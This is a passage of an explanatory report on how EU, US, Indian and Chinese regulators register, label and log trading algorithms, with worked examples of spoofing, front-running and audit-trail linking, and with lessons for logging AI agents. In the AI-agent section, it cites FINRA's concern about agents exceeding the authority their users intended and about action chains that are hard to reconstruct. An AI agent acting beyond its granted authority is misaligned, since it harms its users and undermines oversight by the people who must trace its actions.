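# Regulators' access to trading algorithms and what it suggests for logging AI agents

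## Trading algorithms, market abuse and what regulators can ask to see

A trading algorithm is a program that sets at least one feature of an order to buy or sell a financial instrument, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. Regulators in the United States and Europe can find out who runs one, obtain a record of the orders it sent, or ask how it works. The rules that give them this access serve mainly to police market abuse and explain sudden disruptions. They also bear on the newer question of what records the operators of AI agents should have to keep.

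### One order, from investor to exchange

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 20,000 shares of a company that trades at about $10. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the two basic choices in its bulletin *Understanding Order Types*. A market order generally executes immediately at the best available price, but that price is not guaranteed. A limit order sets the worst price the investor will accept, and it may never execute.

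Either way, an order to buy 20,000 shares could push the price up if it reached the market all at once, so the fund hands it to a broker, whose algorithm breaks it into smaller "child" orders. A second program, called a smart order router, sends these to exchanges and private trading venues. Brokers once did much of this by hand, as the SEC noted in *Disclosure of Order Handling Information* (2016).

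One child order might be to buy 500 shares at no more than $10.00. The exchange keeps an order book, a list of outstanding buy and sell orders sorted by price. The highest price any buyer is offering (the bid) is $10.00, for 600 shares. The lowest price any seller will take (the ask) is $10.02, for 300 shares. Nobody will sell at the fund's price, so its order joins the queue behind the 600 shares already waiting. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) matches orders by price-time priority, which means the best price trades first and, among equal prices, the oldest order trades first.

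A seller's market order for 800 shares arrives. It matches with the 600 shares at the head of the queue and then with 200 of the fund's 500. Each match is an execution, so the fund's order is now partially executed. When the price starts to rise, the broker's algorithm cancels the remaining 300 shares and sends a new order at $10.02, which executes immediately against the waiting seller. Traders may cancel any order at any time before it executes, as *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) notes in a similar walk-through, and spoofers depend on being able to do this.

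The first child order produced four events: creation, routing, partial execution and cancellation. Forty such orders would produce 160 events, all for a single purchase by a fund. An order audit trail is a time-stamped record of every such event.

The broker's order-splitting program legally counts as a trading algorithm, but a router that only picks the venue does not. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's Handbook entry *algorithmic trading* makes this distinction, following EU law. The entry also requires "limited or no human intervention", but under EU guidance a firm in most cases cannot avoid the definition by involving a person. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), a law-firm summary, trading counts as algorithmic if a program determines any parameter of the order for purposes beyond routing or post-trade processing, even where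 a human intervenes.

High-frequency trading is a fast form of algorithmic trading. The FCA's entry for *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* defines it by three features: infrastructure that minimises delay, such as a server placed next to the exchange's own; a system that handles individual orders with no human intervention; and a high rate of orders, quotes or cancellations within the day. US law had no precise definition of it when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the subject in *High-Frequency Trading* (2014).

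In the simplest trading strategies, which are lawful, a firm buys on one exchange and sells on another where the price is slightly higher. The price gaps are tiny and last fractions of a second, so the firm needs both speed and volume. Ripple (2017), a federal appeals judge, describes these strategies in *United States v. Michael Coscia*, which also contains one of the clearest public descriptions of a trading algorithm built to deceive.

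### The regulators

In the United States, the SEC oversees the markets in shares and listed options. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives, including futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. All three bring civil cases against spoofing, and the Department of Justice brings criminal ones, according to King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*.

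In the EU, national authorities supervise the firms. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) tries to keep supervision consistent across countries and issued a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading for that purpose (ESMA, 2026). The FCA is the UK's national regulator. Several authorities can pursue one trader over the same conduct. Michael Coscia settled with both the CFTC and the FCA before US prosecutors tried him for the same trading, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017).

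MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, is the EU's main law on financial markets. It has applied since 3 January 2018, after a year's delay that Citibank's *Step Change* (2016) attributes partly to the many detailed standards still to be written. It introduced the first EU-wide rules on algorithmic trading (Kroll, *MiFID II-algorithmic trading, high frequency trading and market making*, 2015), and the core ones are in Article 17.

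### Spoofing and front-running

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. Ripple gives an example from corn futures, in which the price is $3.05 a bushel and a trader wants to pay $3.00. The trader places a small buy order at $3.00, then large sell orders at $3.04, $3.03 and so on down. Other participants see what looks like heavy selling and lower their own prices. The small order fills at $3.00, and the trader cancels the large ones within milliseconds. The trader can then do the reverse, using large buy orders to sell at $3.10, and earn $2,500 on 25,000 bushels. Placing false orders at several price levels in this way is also called layering, which *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) treats alongside spoofing.

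Coscia did this with software in 2011. In one round of copper trading he offered five contracts at 32755, above the market, while his program placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The price rose and his five contracts sold. He then bid for five at 32750 while the program placed sell orders totalling 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765. The price fell, he bought, and the program cancelled the large orders. The sequence took about two-thirds of a second. Over roughly ten weeks he repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million. A jury convicted him, and he received a three-year prison sentence.

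Spoofing is hard to police because cancelling orders is normal. Coscia argued on appeal that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and that nothing tangible separated his intentions from theirs. The legal test is what the trader intended when placing the order. In its guidance *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the CFTC recounts its earlier proposal that recklessness would not be enough and that good-faith cancellations would not count as spoofing. It also refused to make prosecutors show an intent to manipulate the market, because an intent to cancel is sufficient. Shearman & Sterling's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction Against High-Frequency Trader* describes how the appeals court applied the distinction. A legitimate trader plans to cancel if an independent market event occurs, whereas Coscia never meant his large orders to fill. A trader who broke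 the law could therefore leave the same few entries in an order book as one who did not.

Front-running means trading ahead of a known large order to profit from the price move it will cause. Say a client asks a broker to buy 100,000 shares at around $20.00. The broker first buys 5,000 for its own account at $20.00. The client's order then drives the price to $20.20, and the broker sells for a gain of $1,000. The client has paid more than it needed to because the broker bought the cheapest shares first.

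FINRA's Rule 5270, *Front Running of Block Transactions*, forbids trading on material non-public information about an imminent block trade, which for stocks usually means 10,000 shares or more. The ban also covers options and other instruments tied to the same stock, and customers whom the broker tips off. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Suspends Broker for Sharing Block Trade Information* reports a case in which customers placed 111 orders ahead of block trades after receiving such information from a broker. The broker earned $127,549 in commissions on those orders. In 35 instances institutional customers got worse prices, which cost them about $71,000.

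Each of those 111 orders would look unremarkable by itself. To recognize front-running, an investigator has to know who placed the order, what that person had heard and when the block trade followed. Front-running investigations depend more on evidence of links between people than spoofing investigations do, because spoofing leaves more evidence in the pattern of orders.

### Identity, actions and logic

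Regulators can have three kinds of access to trading algorithms. With access to identity, they learn who runs an algorithm and sometimes which algorithm produced an order. With access to actions, they see the record of what it did. With access to logic, they learn how it works, from a written description of the strategy or, at the extreme, from the source code.

A single paragraph of MiFID II, the second in *Article 17 Algorithmic trading*, contains all three:

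- Identity: a firm must notify its home authority, and the authority of each trading venue it uses as a member or participant, that it engages in algorithmic trading.
- Actions: a firm that uses high-frequency techniques must store accurate, time-sequenced records of all its orders, cancellations, executions and quotations, and hand them over on request.
- Logic: the home authority may require a description of the firm's strategies, the limits on its systems, its main risk controls and its testing. It may also ask for further information about the algorithms at any time.

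Firms send the regulator only the notification without being asked. They keep the order records and strategy descriptions until the regulator requests them, so these are of little use to an authority that does not yet suspect anything, unless it requests them routinely. The United States has gone further in collecting records of trading actions, with a central database of order events called the Consolidated Audit Trail. Proposals to give US regulators easier access to source code caused a bitter dispute.

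Firms guard the logic of their algorithms as a trade secret because rivals could profit from knowing it. If a strategy depends on price gaps of a fraction of a cent, a competitor who copies it takes some of the same gaps. A rival who can recognise a fund's child orders can buy ahead of the rest, a risk the SEC calls information leakage. A rival who knows how an algorithm reacts can also bait it. The programmer who built Coscia's software testified that he understood the purpose was to "get a reaction from the other algorithms". One trading firm lost $480 to the software in 400 milliseconds. If a regulator held a copy of a firm's code, such knowledge could leak from there too. Detailed order records carry some of the same risk, since a skilled analyst can infer a good deal about a strategy from its trades.

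### What a mechanism contributes to a case

The existence of a rule does not show that it helps anyone catch wrongdoing. For any given case or incident, a mechanism may have done one or more of the following, or none of them:

- started the case, by giving someone the first reason to suspect misconduct
- proved it, by supplying evidence for a violation that someone already suspected
- reconstructed an event, by showing what happened and in what order, whether or not anybody broke a rule (US regulators had to do this after the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge and recovery in share prices)

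Detection, in the strict sense, means only the first of these.

Coscia's case shows why the distinction matters. The order records were strong evidence. A compliance director at Intercontinental Exchange testified that Coscia had placed 24,814 large orders there and traded on 0.5% of them, while about 52% of his 6,782 small orders filled. On the Chicago exchange CME, the figures were 0.08% and 36%, according to Davis Polk. The software's logic was also evidence. The program's designer told the jury that Coscia had asked for something that worked like a decoy, and that it cancelled the large orders after a set number of milliseconds, once they had partly filled, or once the small orders had filled completely. This evidence came from a witness at a criminal trial, not from a strategy description filed with a regulator. Ripple's account goes from the 2011 trades to the 2014 indictment without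 dwelling on who first noticed the pattern.

Official accounts often leave such gaps, for ordinary reasons. A judgment or settlement has to establish that someone broke the law, which rarely requires explaining how the suspicion arose. An agency may also want to protect an informant or avoid telling future offenders which patterns its software looks for. If a press release credits "data analysis", analysts may have found the conduct unprompted, or they may have pulled the records after a competitor complained. Unless a source gives the order of events, readers can safely conclude only that the records helped to prove the case.

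Counting cases does not measure deterrence either. If there are 100 spoofers and an authority catches one in ten each year, it brings ten cases. If better surveillance then raises the rate to one in two and deters all but 20 spoofers, the authority still brings ten cases, although spoofing has fallen by four-fifths. The true number of offenders is unknown, and manipulation of this sort is designed to look like legal trading, which *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives as the reason it is hard to detect. A mechanism that has produced no cases may therefore have deterred a great deal of manipulation or none.

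### AI agents and action logs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. It might edit a company's code, book travel or send a payment. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA similarly defines agents as programs that can complete tasks autonomously on behalf of a user. An action log is a time-stamped record of what an agent did, with which tools, for whom and with what result. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the risks FINRA identifies include agents that exceed the authority their user meant to give them and chains of actions that are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

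Trading algorithms are a natural precedent for logging AI agents because they are autonomous software that already acts at scale under legal duties to keep records. Coscia's programs placed more than 450,000 large orders in about ten weeks, far too many for a person to approve one by one, and investigators could still establish what the programs had done. Trading algorithms and AI agents have also begun to overlap, and ESMA's briefing includes a section on the use of AI in algorithmic trading. But every order has a side, a price, a size and a time, and the exchange handles all orders in the same few ways. An agent's next action may be an email, a database query or a bank transfer, and no central body like an exchange records them all in one format.

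## Registering trading firms and labelling their algorithms

Regulators use registers and labels to learn who is running a trading algorithm. A register lists the firms that have filed notice that they trade by algorithm, so the authority knows which firms to supervise. A label is a code that a firm attaches to its orders or trades to identify the trader or the particular algorithm. The authority can use it to find that trader's or algorithm's activity among millions of records.

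### Notification and authorisation in the EU

*Article 17 Algorithmic trading* can require a firm to notify several authorities. A Dutch firm that trades by algorithm as a member of exchanges in Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Madrid must notify the Dutch, German and Spanish authorities. The article sets no form or deadline for the notification and does not require the firm to list its algorithms. If the Dutch authority, as home supervisor, obtains a description of the firm's strategies, it must share that description with the other two on request.

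National authorities set their own procedures, which FIA, a trade association for the derivatives industry, compiled for its members. Poland's authority accepted free-format letters by post, Denmark's accepted free-format e-mails, and the Dutch one supplied a form. Belgium's asked for more detail: the firm's legal entity identifier (a 20-character code that identifies a company in financial records), the exchange and segment where it would use the algorithms, and whether any of the algorithms was a market maker, meaning one that continuously quotes prices to buy and sell.

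High-frequency firms must also obtain authorisation. A company that trades only with its own money is often exempt from authorisation as an investment firm, but it loses that exemption if it uses a high-frequency technique. One part of the test for such a technique is whether the company sends an average of at least two messages a second in a single instrument, or at least four a second across a whole trading venue. The test counts only messages in liquid instruments that the company sends for its own account.

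ESMA's consultation paper *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020) reports that national authorities told ESMA they had not authorised any firm solely because it traded at high frequency. Such firms were nearly always exchange members or had direct access through a member, and either of those already required authorisation.

### Putting the algorithm's name in the record

Germany had introduced both licensing and labelling before MiFID II applied. Its High-Frequency Trading Act took effect on 15 May 2013. The Act required firms that traded at high frequency for their own account on German venues to hold a licence, even if they reached the exchange through a member. It also required exchanges to make their members mark every order generated by an algorithm and identify the algorithm. Members had to start doing so in April 2014.

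MiFID II extended labelling to the whole EU in January 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016), which governs the transaction reports that firms send to their authorities, sets out the details for completed trades. The Commission says it requires firms to name algorithms because an algorithm that makes investment decisions, like a person who does, may be responsible for market abuse. Firms therefore report which person or algorithm decided to buy or sell, and which decided how to carry out the order.

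Here are the main fields of a report on an invented trade, in which a firm buys 200 shares for itself on an exchange:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report status | NEWT | A new report, not a cancellation |
| 4. Executing entity | 529900EXAMPLEFIRM042 | The firm's legal entity identifier |
| 7. Buyer | 529900EXAMPLEFIRM042 | The same firm |
| 16. Seller | 529900EXAMPLECCP0001 | The clearing house, because the exchange does not disclose the seller |
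| 28. Date and time | 2026-03-02T09:15:27.304118Z | Time of execution, in UTC |
| 29. Trading capacity | DEAL | Trading for its own account |
| 30. Quantity | 200 | Shares |
| 33–34. Price and currency | 10.00 EUR | Price per share |
| 41. Instrument | XX0000000001 | The share's identification code |
| 57. Investment decision | SIGNAL07 | The algorithm that decided to buy |
| 59. Execution | SLICER03 | The algorithm that decided how and where |

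If a broker had bought the shares for a pension fund that chose them itself, field 57 would be empty, because a firm fills it in only when it trades for itself or has discretion over what to buy for a client. The broker would still have to name the execution algorithm in field 59. That field also covers a router that only picks the exchange, even though using one requires no notification. The UK has the same rule on investment decisions, in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*.

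Transaction reports cover only completed purchases and sales, which limits their use in detecting spoofing. Coscia's large orders almost never filled, so nearly all of them would have been missing. An authority needs the exchange's order records to see unfilled orders, and Article 48 of MiFID II requires exchanges to have their members flag algorithmic orders and the algorithms that created them.

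### The US large-trader number

The United States labels the trader instead of the algorithm. Under the SEC's Rule 13h-1, a person or firm becomes a large trader by trading 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million worth in a month. Purchases and sales both count, so a firm that buys 200,000 shares at $50 and sells them at the same price that afternoon has traded $20 million and qualifies as a large trader.

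The trader then files Form 13H, which covers its business, its affiliates and the brokers it uses, and updates the form at least once a year. The SEC issues the trader a number, which the trader must give to its brokers. The brokers attach the number to their records of the trader's trades and supply those records when the SEC asks. Large traders had to comply from December 2011.

The thresholds depend on volume, so the rule covers a slow investor who makes one very large purchase but not a fast algorithm that trades small amounts. A firm with fifty algorithms can trade with all of them under one identification number. The SEC can use that number to assemble the firm's trades across several brokers, which would otherwise be laborious, but it has to ask the firm which algorithm made which trades.

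### India and China

India has moved furthest towards approving algorithms one at a time. Its securities regulator, SEBI, published rules in February 2025 for retail investors, whose use of automated trading through brokers' software interfaces had grown. A broker must get the exchange's approval for each algorithm it offers, and every algorithmic order carries an identifier that the exchange issues. Outside companies that supply algorithms must register with the exchange. Investors who write their own algorithms need to register them through the broker only if they send orders above a set rate, initially ten a second. SEBI planned to start applying the rules in August 2025 but postponed them and phased them in, requiring all brokers to comply by 1 April 2026.

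China requires investors to report before they start programme trading, in which software generates or submits the orders. Under the China Securities Regulatory Commission's rules, which took effect on 8 October 2024, they report the account, the source and size of the funds, the type of strategy and the software used. The stock exchanges' more detailed rules followed on 7 July 2025. These treat an account as high-frequency if it sends 300 orders and cancellations in one second or 20,000 in one day. The owner of such an account must also report where the servers are, how the system performed in tests and what happens if the system fails.

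China's daily threshold is lower than the EU's test for a single instrument. A firm that just met the EU test by sending two messages a second would send about 61,000 over an 8.5-hour European session.

### When a changed algorithm becomes a new one

Programmers constantly adjust trading algorithms, but a label is useful only if it keeps referring to the same thing. Under the European Commission's regulation, the firm must assign a unique label to each "set of code or trading strategy" that makes up the algorithm and use it consistently for that algorithm or version. The label must also stay unique over time.

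The "or" gives firms some choice over when to issue a new identifier. For example, a firm might shorten the time its algorithm waits before cancelling an unfilled order from five seconds to a tenth of a second. The code has changed but the strategy arguably has not, so the firm could defend either keeping the old identifier or issuing a new one. If it keeps the old one, an investigator sees an abrupt change in behaviour under a single identifier and has to work out why. But a firm that issues a new identifier after every adjustment leaves the investigator with dozens of short histories and no indication of which belong together.

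ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes a similar problem with how firms count strategies. A firm may count its trading across many instruments and exchanges as one strategy, or claim to have thousands. ESMA now defines a strategy as a set of decision logic that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective and results in observable trading behaviour.

ESMA also defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. The shorter wait would qualify, and so would retraining a machine-learning component. Firms must time-stamp, approve and record such changes, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires someone designated by senior management to review them beforehand. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody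 has tested. But it offers the definition to settle when a firm should retest an algorithm, and does not require the firm to relabel it. The change records are probably better evidence than the labels anyway, provided the firm kept them honestly.

India has stricter rules on changes to algorithms. A broker needs the exchange's approval to modify an approved algorithm, and if the investor cannot see the algorithm's logic, the supplier must register it again whenever that logic changes. These rules should keep the identifier tied to known behaviour, but someone at the exchange has to process every change, which would be a heavy burden for a firm that recalibrates daily.

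Because firms choose their own codes, the authority also cannot tell from the reports when two firms are running the same algorithm bought from the same software company. ESMA's briefing makes each firm fully responsible for the algorithms it buys, but that does not link the two firms' codes.

When several algorithms, or an algorithm and a person, take part in executing a trade, the firm must name only the one primarily responsible, using criteria it has set in advance. If one program sizes an order, another times it and a trader approves it, only one of them appears in field 59.

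### Foreign firms and borrowed access

Direct electronic access lets a client of an exchange member send orders straight to the exchange under the member's trading code. The client may pass this access on to its own clients. For example, a broker in Frankfurt might give access to a firm in London, which passes it to a fund in Singapore whose algorithm makes all the decisions.

The Frankfurt broker must notify its authority that it provides access, but when ESMA consulted in 2020, no rule required it to say how many clients used the access or whether they passed it on. Only members and participants of the exchange had to notify authorities of algorithmic trading, so the London firm and the Singapore fund did not. The broker had to be able to separate the Singapore fund's orders from the others, but it did not have to know whose they were.

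In its final report, ESMA (2021) proposed that brokers give authorities a list of everyone using the brokers' market access, including clients of clients, and update it every year. Most respondents objected that the authorities could already find these names in transaction reports. ESMA replied that the reports may not identify the user, for instance when the user is not the beneficial owner of what it trades.

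MiFID II also leaves a gap for firms from outside the EU. Those without an EU branch fall under each country's national rules, which ESMA found to vary widely. A few filed notifications even though the directive does not provide for it. ESMA recommended that foreign high-frequency firms obtain EU authorisation unless their home supervision is equivalent. Most respondents opposed this, and some warned that the firms would leave EU markets. ESMA was not convinced, because some member states already required authorisation without any fundamental effect on trading.

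The 2026 ESMA briefing assigns responsibility in these cases. If the client is not an investment firm under MiFID II, the broker that provides the access is solely responsible for the client's compliance, and the broker's home authority supervises it. In the example, the German authority can hold the Frankfurt broker to account for the Singapore fund's algorithm. This is sensible when the authority cannot reach the operator, though it may still have to go through two intermediaries to find out who the operator is.

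### What authorities did with the notifications

Authorities in 18 countries (17 EU members and Norway) had received 246 notifications from firms based in their own country by the 2020 consultation. Five countries, led by Germany with 81, accounted for 178 of them. The same authorities had also received 911 notifications as supervisors of trading venues. The 2021 report gives the same total of 911 but lists 288 for Germany instead of 327, so its country figures add up to only 872.

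The counts are also an imperfect guide to who was trading. On the largest venues, typically 42% to 60% of members had notified, and on some regional exchanges fewer than 10% had. Very few companies exempt from authorisation, such as certain commodity traders, had filed the notice the law still required.

Only a few of the authorities ESMA asked had formal rules for notifications, and a couple gave firms guidance on what to include, such as the number of algorithms, a short description of each and how they depended on one another. Few had set a deadline. Authorities seldom contacted each other about the firms they had in common. A limited number used their power to request further information, mostly during periodic inspections, and only a handful did so regularly. ESMA notes that algorithmic trading firms are concentrated in a few countries, so many authorities had little to ask about.

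ESMA's 2021 report recommended a common template, which firms could start using voluntarily, and a duty to notify "without undue delay", which would require changing the directive. ESMA saw no case for an overhaul. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading* (2021), ESMA found no fundamental issues and concluded that the regime had delivered on its objectives.

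In its 2026 briefing, ESMA warns that without a common minimum definition of an algorithm, firms may under-report their systems and fail to apply the required controls. It therefore supplies a non-binding definition. ESMA also observes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. If so, a supervisor learns very little from a notice that a firm trades by algorithm, and the Belgian authority's extra questions are more useful than the notice.

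### Registers and labels in misconduct cases

The notification chapters of ESMA's consultation and final report mention no misconduct case that began with a notification or an algorithm identifier. This is weak evidence that there are none, because the chapters deal with forms, deadlines and requests for information. India's retail rules came too late to have prompted SEBI's case against the US trading firm Jane Street, in which SEBI issued an interim order in July 2025.

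There is also reason to expect few such cases, since a spoofer's notification looks the same as an honest firm's. A register by itself can reveal only a failure to register, which an authority could find by comparing its list with the algorithm codes in an exchange's order records.

Labels are more useful once somebody has noticed a pattern. If Coscia's programs had carried identifiers, an analyst suspicious of a few copper trades could have retrieved every order with the same codes, across ten weeks and several markets, and calculated how many had filled. An exchange could also run that calculation for every code each night and look at the outliers. Analysing the orders would then raise the suspicion, and the labels would be used to sort them. One reason ESMA gives for its 2026 definitions is that supervisors need to link abusive or disorderly trading to a specific strategy. It says this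 is difficult when a firm runs several algorithms at once and nobody agrees on what counts as a strategy.

Authorities also classify trading to measure it. For its 2020 consultation, ESMA collected figures from 52 venues on high-frequency, other algorithmic and non-algorithmic trading. High-frequency trading made up around 60% of share trading in 2018 and 2019. In bonds, other algorithmic trading rose from almost nothing to about 80% within two quarters of 2019. This abrupt jump may partly reflect how firms or venues classified their trades. Without these categories, researchers have to infer high-frequency trading from behaviour, such as how quickly a trader cancels orders, and may misclassify fast market makers.

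## How an order audit trail records and links events

An algorithm identifier is one entry in a much longer record that also shows when the order arrived, at what price, how it changed and how it ended. EU and US regulators want much the same facts but collect them differently. In the EU, exchanges and trading firms keep their own order records and hand them over when an authority asks. In the United States, exchanges and brokers send theirs every trading day to one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which links them.

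### What an EU exchange records

The EU sets its detailed reporting rules in regulatory technical standards (RTS), which ESMA drafts and the European Commission adopts. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017), the standard for order records known as RTS 24, lists 51 fields that exchanges and other trading venues must keep for each order, where applicable. The fields include the member that sent the order, its client, the price and quantity, and the person or algorithm responsible.

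Every event in the order's life also gets a time, a sequence number and a four-letter code. The main codes are:

- NEWO: the exchange receives a new order
- REME: the member or its client changes the order
- REMA: the exchange's systems change it automatically
- PARF and FILL: the order executes in part or in full
- CAME: the member or its client cancels it
- CAMO: the exchange cancels it
- EXPI: the order reaches the end of its validity period

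The separate cancellation codes are useful in spoofing cases because only CAME records a decision by the trader. An order that the exchange removed, or that lapsed at the end of the day, is much weaker evidence of what the trader intended.

Other fields let an analyst rebuild the order book at any moment. One holds the quantity that other traders could see, and another holds the full quantity, including any hidden part. A priority time stamp determines the order's place in the queue and changes whenever the order loses or gains priority. In a spoofing case, it matters whether the large orders were at the front of the queue, where they risked being executed, or behind thousands of other shares.

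The exchange may store this data in any format, but must provide it in the prescribed format when the authority requests it. Article 25 of MiFIR, the regulation that accompanies MiFID II, requires exchanges to keep their order data for at least five years, according to ESMA's online rulebook. Investment firms must also keep records of their own orders and trades for five years. Under a separate standard, RTS 6, firms that use high-frequency techniques must record each order immediately after sending it, also in a set format. An authority can therefore compare what such a firm sent with what the exchange received.

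Firms report completed trades to their national authority daily, without waiting for a request, under RTS 22, the standard behind the sample transaction report in the previous section. An EU authority therefore already holds data on the trades of the firms it supervises, but it usually has to ask for records of cancelled orders.

### The CAT's daisy chain

The SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to design the CAT in 2012 and approved their plan in 2016. They told the SEC in July 2024 that the CAT was fully in place, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). A FINRA subsidiary operates it. The database covers listed shares and options, and shares traded over the counter, but not futures, so it would have held none of Coscia's orders. Until 31 July 2030, floor brokers and market makers also need not report the orders and quotes they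 call out on an exchange floor.

Brokers and exchanges report each time they originate, receive, route, change, execute or cancel an order. When one firm routes an order to another, both firms report it, and their reports share an identifier that lets the database match them. The CAT plan calls this method of linking each record to the next a daisy chain.

Suppose a fund asks its broker to buy 1,000 shares at no more than $10.00. The broker sends 600 to Exchange X and 400 to Exchange Y. Exchange Y fills all 400 at once. Exchange X fills 350, and half a minute later the fund cancels the remaining 250. The table lists the ten events that the broker and the exchanges would report, with invented identifiers and times in seconds after 10:00. It leaves out a later report that allocates the shares to the fund's account.

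| Record | Reporter | Event | Shares | Identifiers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broker | Receives the fund's order | 1,000 | B17 | 0.000 |
| 2 | Broker | Routes part to Exchange X | 600 | B17, R1 | 0.012 |
| 3 | Exchange X | Accepts the order | 600 | R1, X903 | 0.009 |
| 4 | Broker | Routes part to Exchange Y | 400 | B17, R2 | 0.013 |
| 5 | Exchange Y | Accepts the order | 400 | R2, Y455 | 0.011 |
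| 6 | Exchange Y | Executes all of it | 400 | Y455 | 0.012 |
| 7 | Exchange X | Executes part of it | 350 | X903 | 2.140 |
| 8 | Broker | Receives the fund's cancellation | 250 | B17 | 30.000 |
| 9 | Broker | Sends the cancellation to Exchange X | 250 | B17, R1 | 30.004 |
| 10 | Exchange X | Cancels the remainder | 250 | X903 | 30.002 |

Although the broker doesn't know the code X903 and Exchange X doesn't know B17, the database can link the two because R1 appears with B17 in record 2 and with X903 in record 3. It links Exchange Y's records in the same way through R2. It then adds a single code of its own, the CAT-Order-ID, to all ten records. A regulator who searches for that code sees one order for 1,000 shares, of which the fund bought 750 (400 on Exchange Y and 350 on Exchange X) and cancelled 250.

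The chain breaks if anybody reports a wrong identifier. If Exchange X had entered R7 instead of R1 in record 3, its three records would describe an order that came from nowhere, and the broker's route to Exchange X would lead nowhere. The database looks for such breaks and sends them back for correction, which takes several days. If T is the day of the trade, the deadlines, all in US Eastern Time, are:

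| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| T+1, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges submit their records |
| T+1, noon | The operator sends them the first list of errors |
| T+2, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw data |
| T+3, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges submit corrections |
| T+6, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the corrected and linked data |

Regulators can therefore use the CAT to find manipulation from last week or to study a pattern that has lasted for months, but not to stop manipulation in progress.

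The records also arrive in a range of formats, which the operator has to convert into one. SEC staff say this causes problems later in processing and interpreting the data. The SEC has asked whether everyone should report in a common industry format, such as the FIX protocol that many firms already use for trading messages.

### The same order under EU rules

If the fund, the broker and both exchanges were in the EU, the exchanges would hold five records between them. Exchange X would have a NEWO for 600 shares, a PARF for 350 and a CAME for the remaining 250. Exchange Y would have a NEWO and a FILL for 400. The broker would report the two trades to its authority as usual, but those reports would not include the 250 shares that the fund cancelled.

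These records don't show that the two exchange orders began as one. RTS 24 requires an order's code to be unique only within one order book, for one instrument, on one trading day. It has no field for a parent order that a broker has split between exchanges. An investigator would have to match the two halves by client, broker, share and time, or get the broker's own records. If Exchange X were in Paris and Exchange Y in Frankfurt, the French and German authorities would each have to request their half.

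Matching by client does not always work either. A broker that pools several clients' orders enters the flag AGGR in place of a client's name. The exchange is also only required to record its member's direct client, not clients further down the chain. In the earlier example, where a Singapore fund reaches a Frankfurt broker through a London firm, the exchange's record may name the London firm and not the fund.

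The EU design suits an investigator who already has a suspect, a share and a date. Central collection helps most before the investigator has these, because staff at the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges can search everyone's orders for a pattern without asking any firm for data, which also avoids alerting the firm. In a letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) says it uses the CAT to look for spoofing, layering, insider trading and front-running. It also uses the data to decide which firms to examine and what to look at, so it has to request less from them.

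This requires storing an enormous amount of data about people nobody suspects. The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or roughly 600 billion per trading day, about ten times the volume its planners had expected. Because of the resulting cost, the SEC has let the exchanges and FINRA delete CAT data after three years, sooner than EU exchanges may delete theirs. An authority that requests data instead also avoids holding a single store of sensitive trading data that somebody might steal.

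An EU authority that collected every order from its own exchanges would still see only part of a strategy that spread across several countries.

### Clocks

In the table of ten events, the timestamps show Exchange X accepting the order at 0.009 seconds, three milliseconds before the broker sends it. Neither firm has necessarily broken a rule, because the broker's clock could be five milliseconds fast. The CAT plan, as the SEC approved it in 2016, lets a broker's clock differ from the US national time standard by up to 50 milliseconds, and an exchange's by up to 100 microseconds (millionths of a second). The shared identifier R1 links both records to the same order, so the broker must have sent it before Exchange X accepted it, whatever the timestamps show.

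Events with no identifier in common have only their time stamps to put them in order. The EU's clock rules used to be in RTS 25. New ones replaced them on 2 March 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ five Level 2 measures relating to the consolidated tape* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), exchanges and their members must set their clocks by Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time. The precision depends on how fast they trade. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) give the limits:

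| Who or what | Largest permitted difference from UTC | Unit of the time stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange that processes an order within 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| Slower exchange | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |
| Firm using a high-frequency technique | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| Firm trading by voice or negotiating a trade | 1 second | 1 second |

Now suppose that two high-frequency firms, P and Q, each send an order for the same share. Firm P's record puts its order at 100 microseconds after ten o'clock, and Firm Q's puts its own at 250 microseconds. It looks as if P was first by 150 microseconds. But each clock may be up to 100 microseconds fast or slow:

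- P really sent its order somewhere between 0 and 200 microseconds after ten.
- Q really sent its order somewhere between 150 and 350 microseconds after ten.

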